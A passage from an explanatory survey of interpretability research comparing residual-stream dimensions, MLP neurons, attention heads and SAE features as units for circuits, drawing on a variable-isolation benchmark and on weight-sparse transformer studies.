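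| Answer position, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| A city's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| A city's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| A city's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

Over these eight variables, learned directions average 73, standard dimensions 67, and principal components and SAE features 59 each. The order is the same in Gemma 2 2B, where learned directions average 70, standard dimensions 62, and the other two about 55. Dimensions outperform SAE features even though both use the same kind of mask and the same supervision. Mueller and colleagues conclude that standard dimensions can be useful units, but directions not aligned with the basis are generally better.

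The benchmark doesn't measure sparsity, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the circuit experiments. A mask gets no extra credit for selecting 20 dimensions instead of 2,000. Even a random direction has 90% of its squared length in fewer than half of the dimensions, so a large mask can capture most of a variable that is spread across many dimensions, as long as it doesn't copy too much of the other variables.

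Principal components are the closest comparison here to a rotation control, because they are another set of perpendicular axes. In Llama, dimensions score higher than principal components for seven of the eight variables. But the two methods are almost tied on the science questions, and the colour questions had only about 100 training examples, which Mueller and colleagues suspect was too few for good principal components. Principal components also differ from random axes because they follow the directions of greatest variance. The results suggest a modest advantage for the standard basis, which a comparison with random rotations could confirm.

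Later methods have improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from methods that transform the vector nonlinearly before selecting units. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions, each with its own local directions. This method consistently beat the unsupervised baselines on the multiple-choice and city tasks, and was often competitive with supervised methods. These gains favour learned units over individual dimensions, at least for isolating variables.

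### Training a model to use few dimensions

Ordinary training does not push a model to confine each concept to a few dimensions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) put strong pressure on models to do so by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every optimizer step. Only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in their sparsest models, so each MLP neuron could read from and write to only a few residual stream dimensions (which they call "residual channels").

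A limit on non-zero weights breaks the rotation symmetry directly, because a block that reads a single dimension needs more non-zero weights after a rotation. The limit therefore favours features that line up with individual dimensions. As expected, Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as the weights became sparser.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside it was replaced with its mean activation. An edge in these circuits is a single non-zero weight. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating the circuits severely impaired performance,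 so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of this difference arises because the researchers count every edge, even if its weight hardly matters. Ten dimensions that feed ten MLP neurons have 100 edges between them in a dense model, but might have only ten in a sparse model. The comparison also uses the standard basis for both models, so it doesn't show how small the dense model's circuits would be with SAE features.

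The individual circuits are more convincing evidence that dimensions can hold concepts. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP detects an opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head in layer 10 finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An opening bracket writes to dimensions 759, 826 and 1711. An attention head averages this signal over the preceding text and writes the result to dimension 1249, whose size represents the list's nesting depth. A second head compares this value with a threshold and writes to dimension 1079 only when the list is nested.

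This explanation predicts that the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one when the list is long, because the opening brackets make up a smaller share of the text and their average should fall. The model did make this mistake, and its errors tracked the value of dimension 1249. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar algorithm but doesn't show that they store the nesting depth in a single dimension.

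Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the models improved both, but the researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Even in these sparse models, the circuits for more complex tasks spread some concepts over several units that also had other functions.

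To connect sparse models to ordinary ones, the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with learned maps that translate between the two residual streams. One dimension of the sparse model encoded the type of quotation mark. When they changed it and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. But the map can turn one dimension of the sparse model into a direction across all the dense model's dimensions, much as an SAE does, so the experiment is evidence that a direction in the dense model is meaningful, but not that any single dimension is.

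*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds a similar contrast for single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, but this was not true of dense models such as Pythia-70M. Weight-sparse transformers show that training can produce dimensions with clear meanings, but we can't assume ordinary models have them.

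### The four units compared

No study has tested all four units on the same behaviour with the same ranking method and a fair count. The table summarizes the most relevant results for ordinary models.

| Unit | Size of the circuit | Isolating one variable in Llama 3.1 8B | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | About 1,500 for half the behaviour in Pythia-70M; MLP output entries need about 100 times as many units as MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | Most contributions spread over many dimensions |
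| MLP neuron | About 200 for nearly all the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B | Not tested | Leaves out attention, and few neurons recur across inputs |
| Attention head | Short lists, but 128 values per head in Llama 3.1 8B | Not tested | Units often shared between unrelated tasks |
| SAE feature | Fewer than 100 nodes for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M; similar to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | Needs a separately trained network and leaves an error |

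MLP neurons are the best-supported choice for explaining a behaviour with few units. They match SAE features in Llama and Gemma, but don't require a separately trained dictionary or introduce reconstruction error. SAE features remain the natural choice for the residual stream, which has no MLP neurons. They clearly outperformed dimensions in Pythia, and in the comparison with sign patterns they did best when a classifier could use only a few features.

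Heads help locate where a model moves information between tokens. However, a short list of heads is not necessarily a sparse account, and a head's total can hide a few important values within it. Dimensions need the largest circuits in these tests. Their good benchmark scores show that a mask over the standard basis can separate variables better than a mask over SAE features, but not that it needs only a few dimensions to do so.
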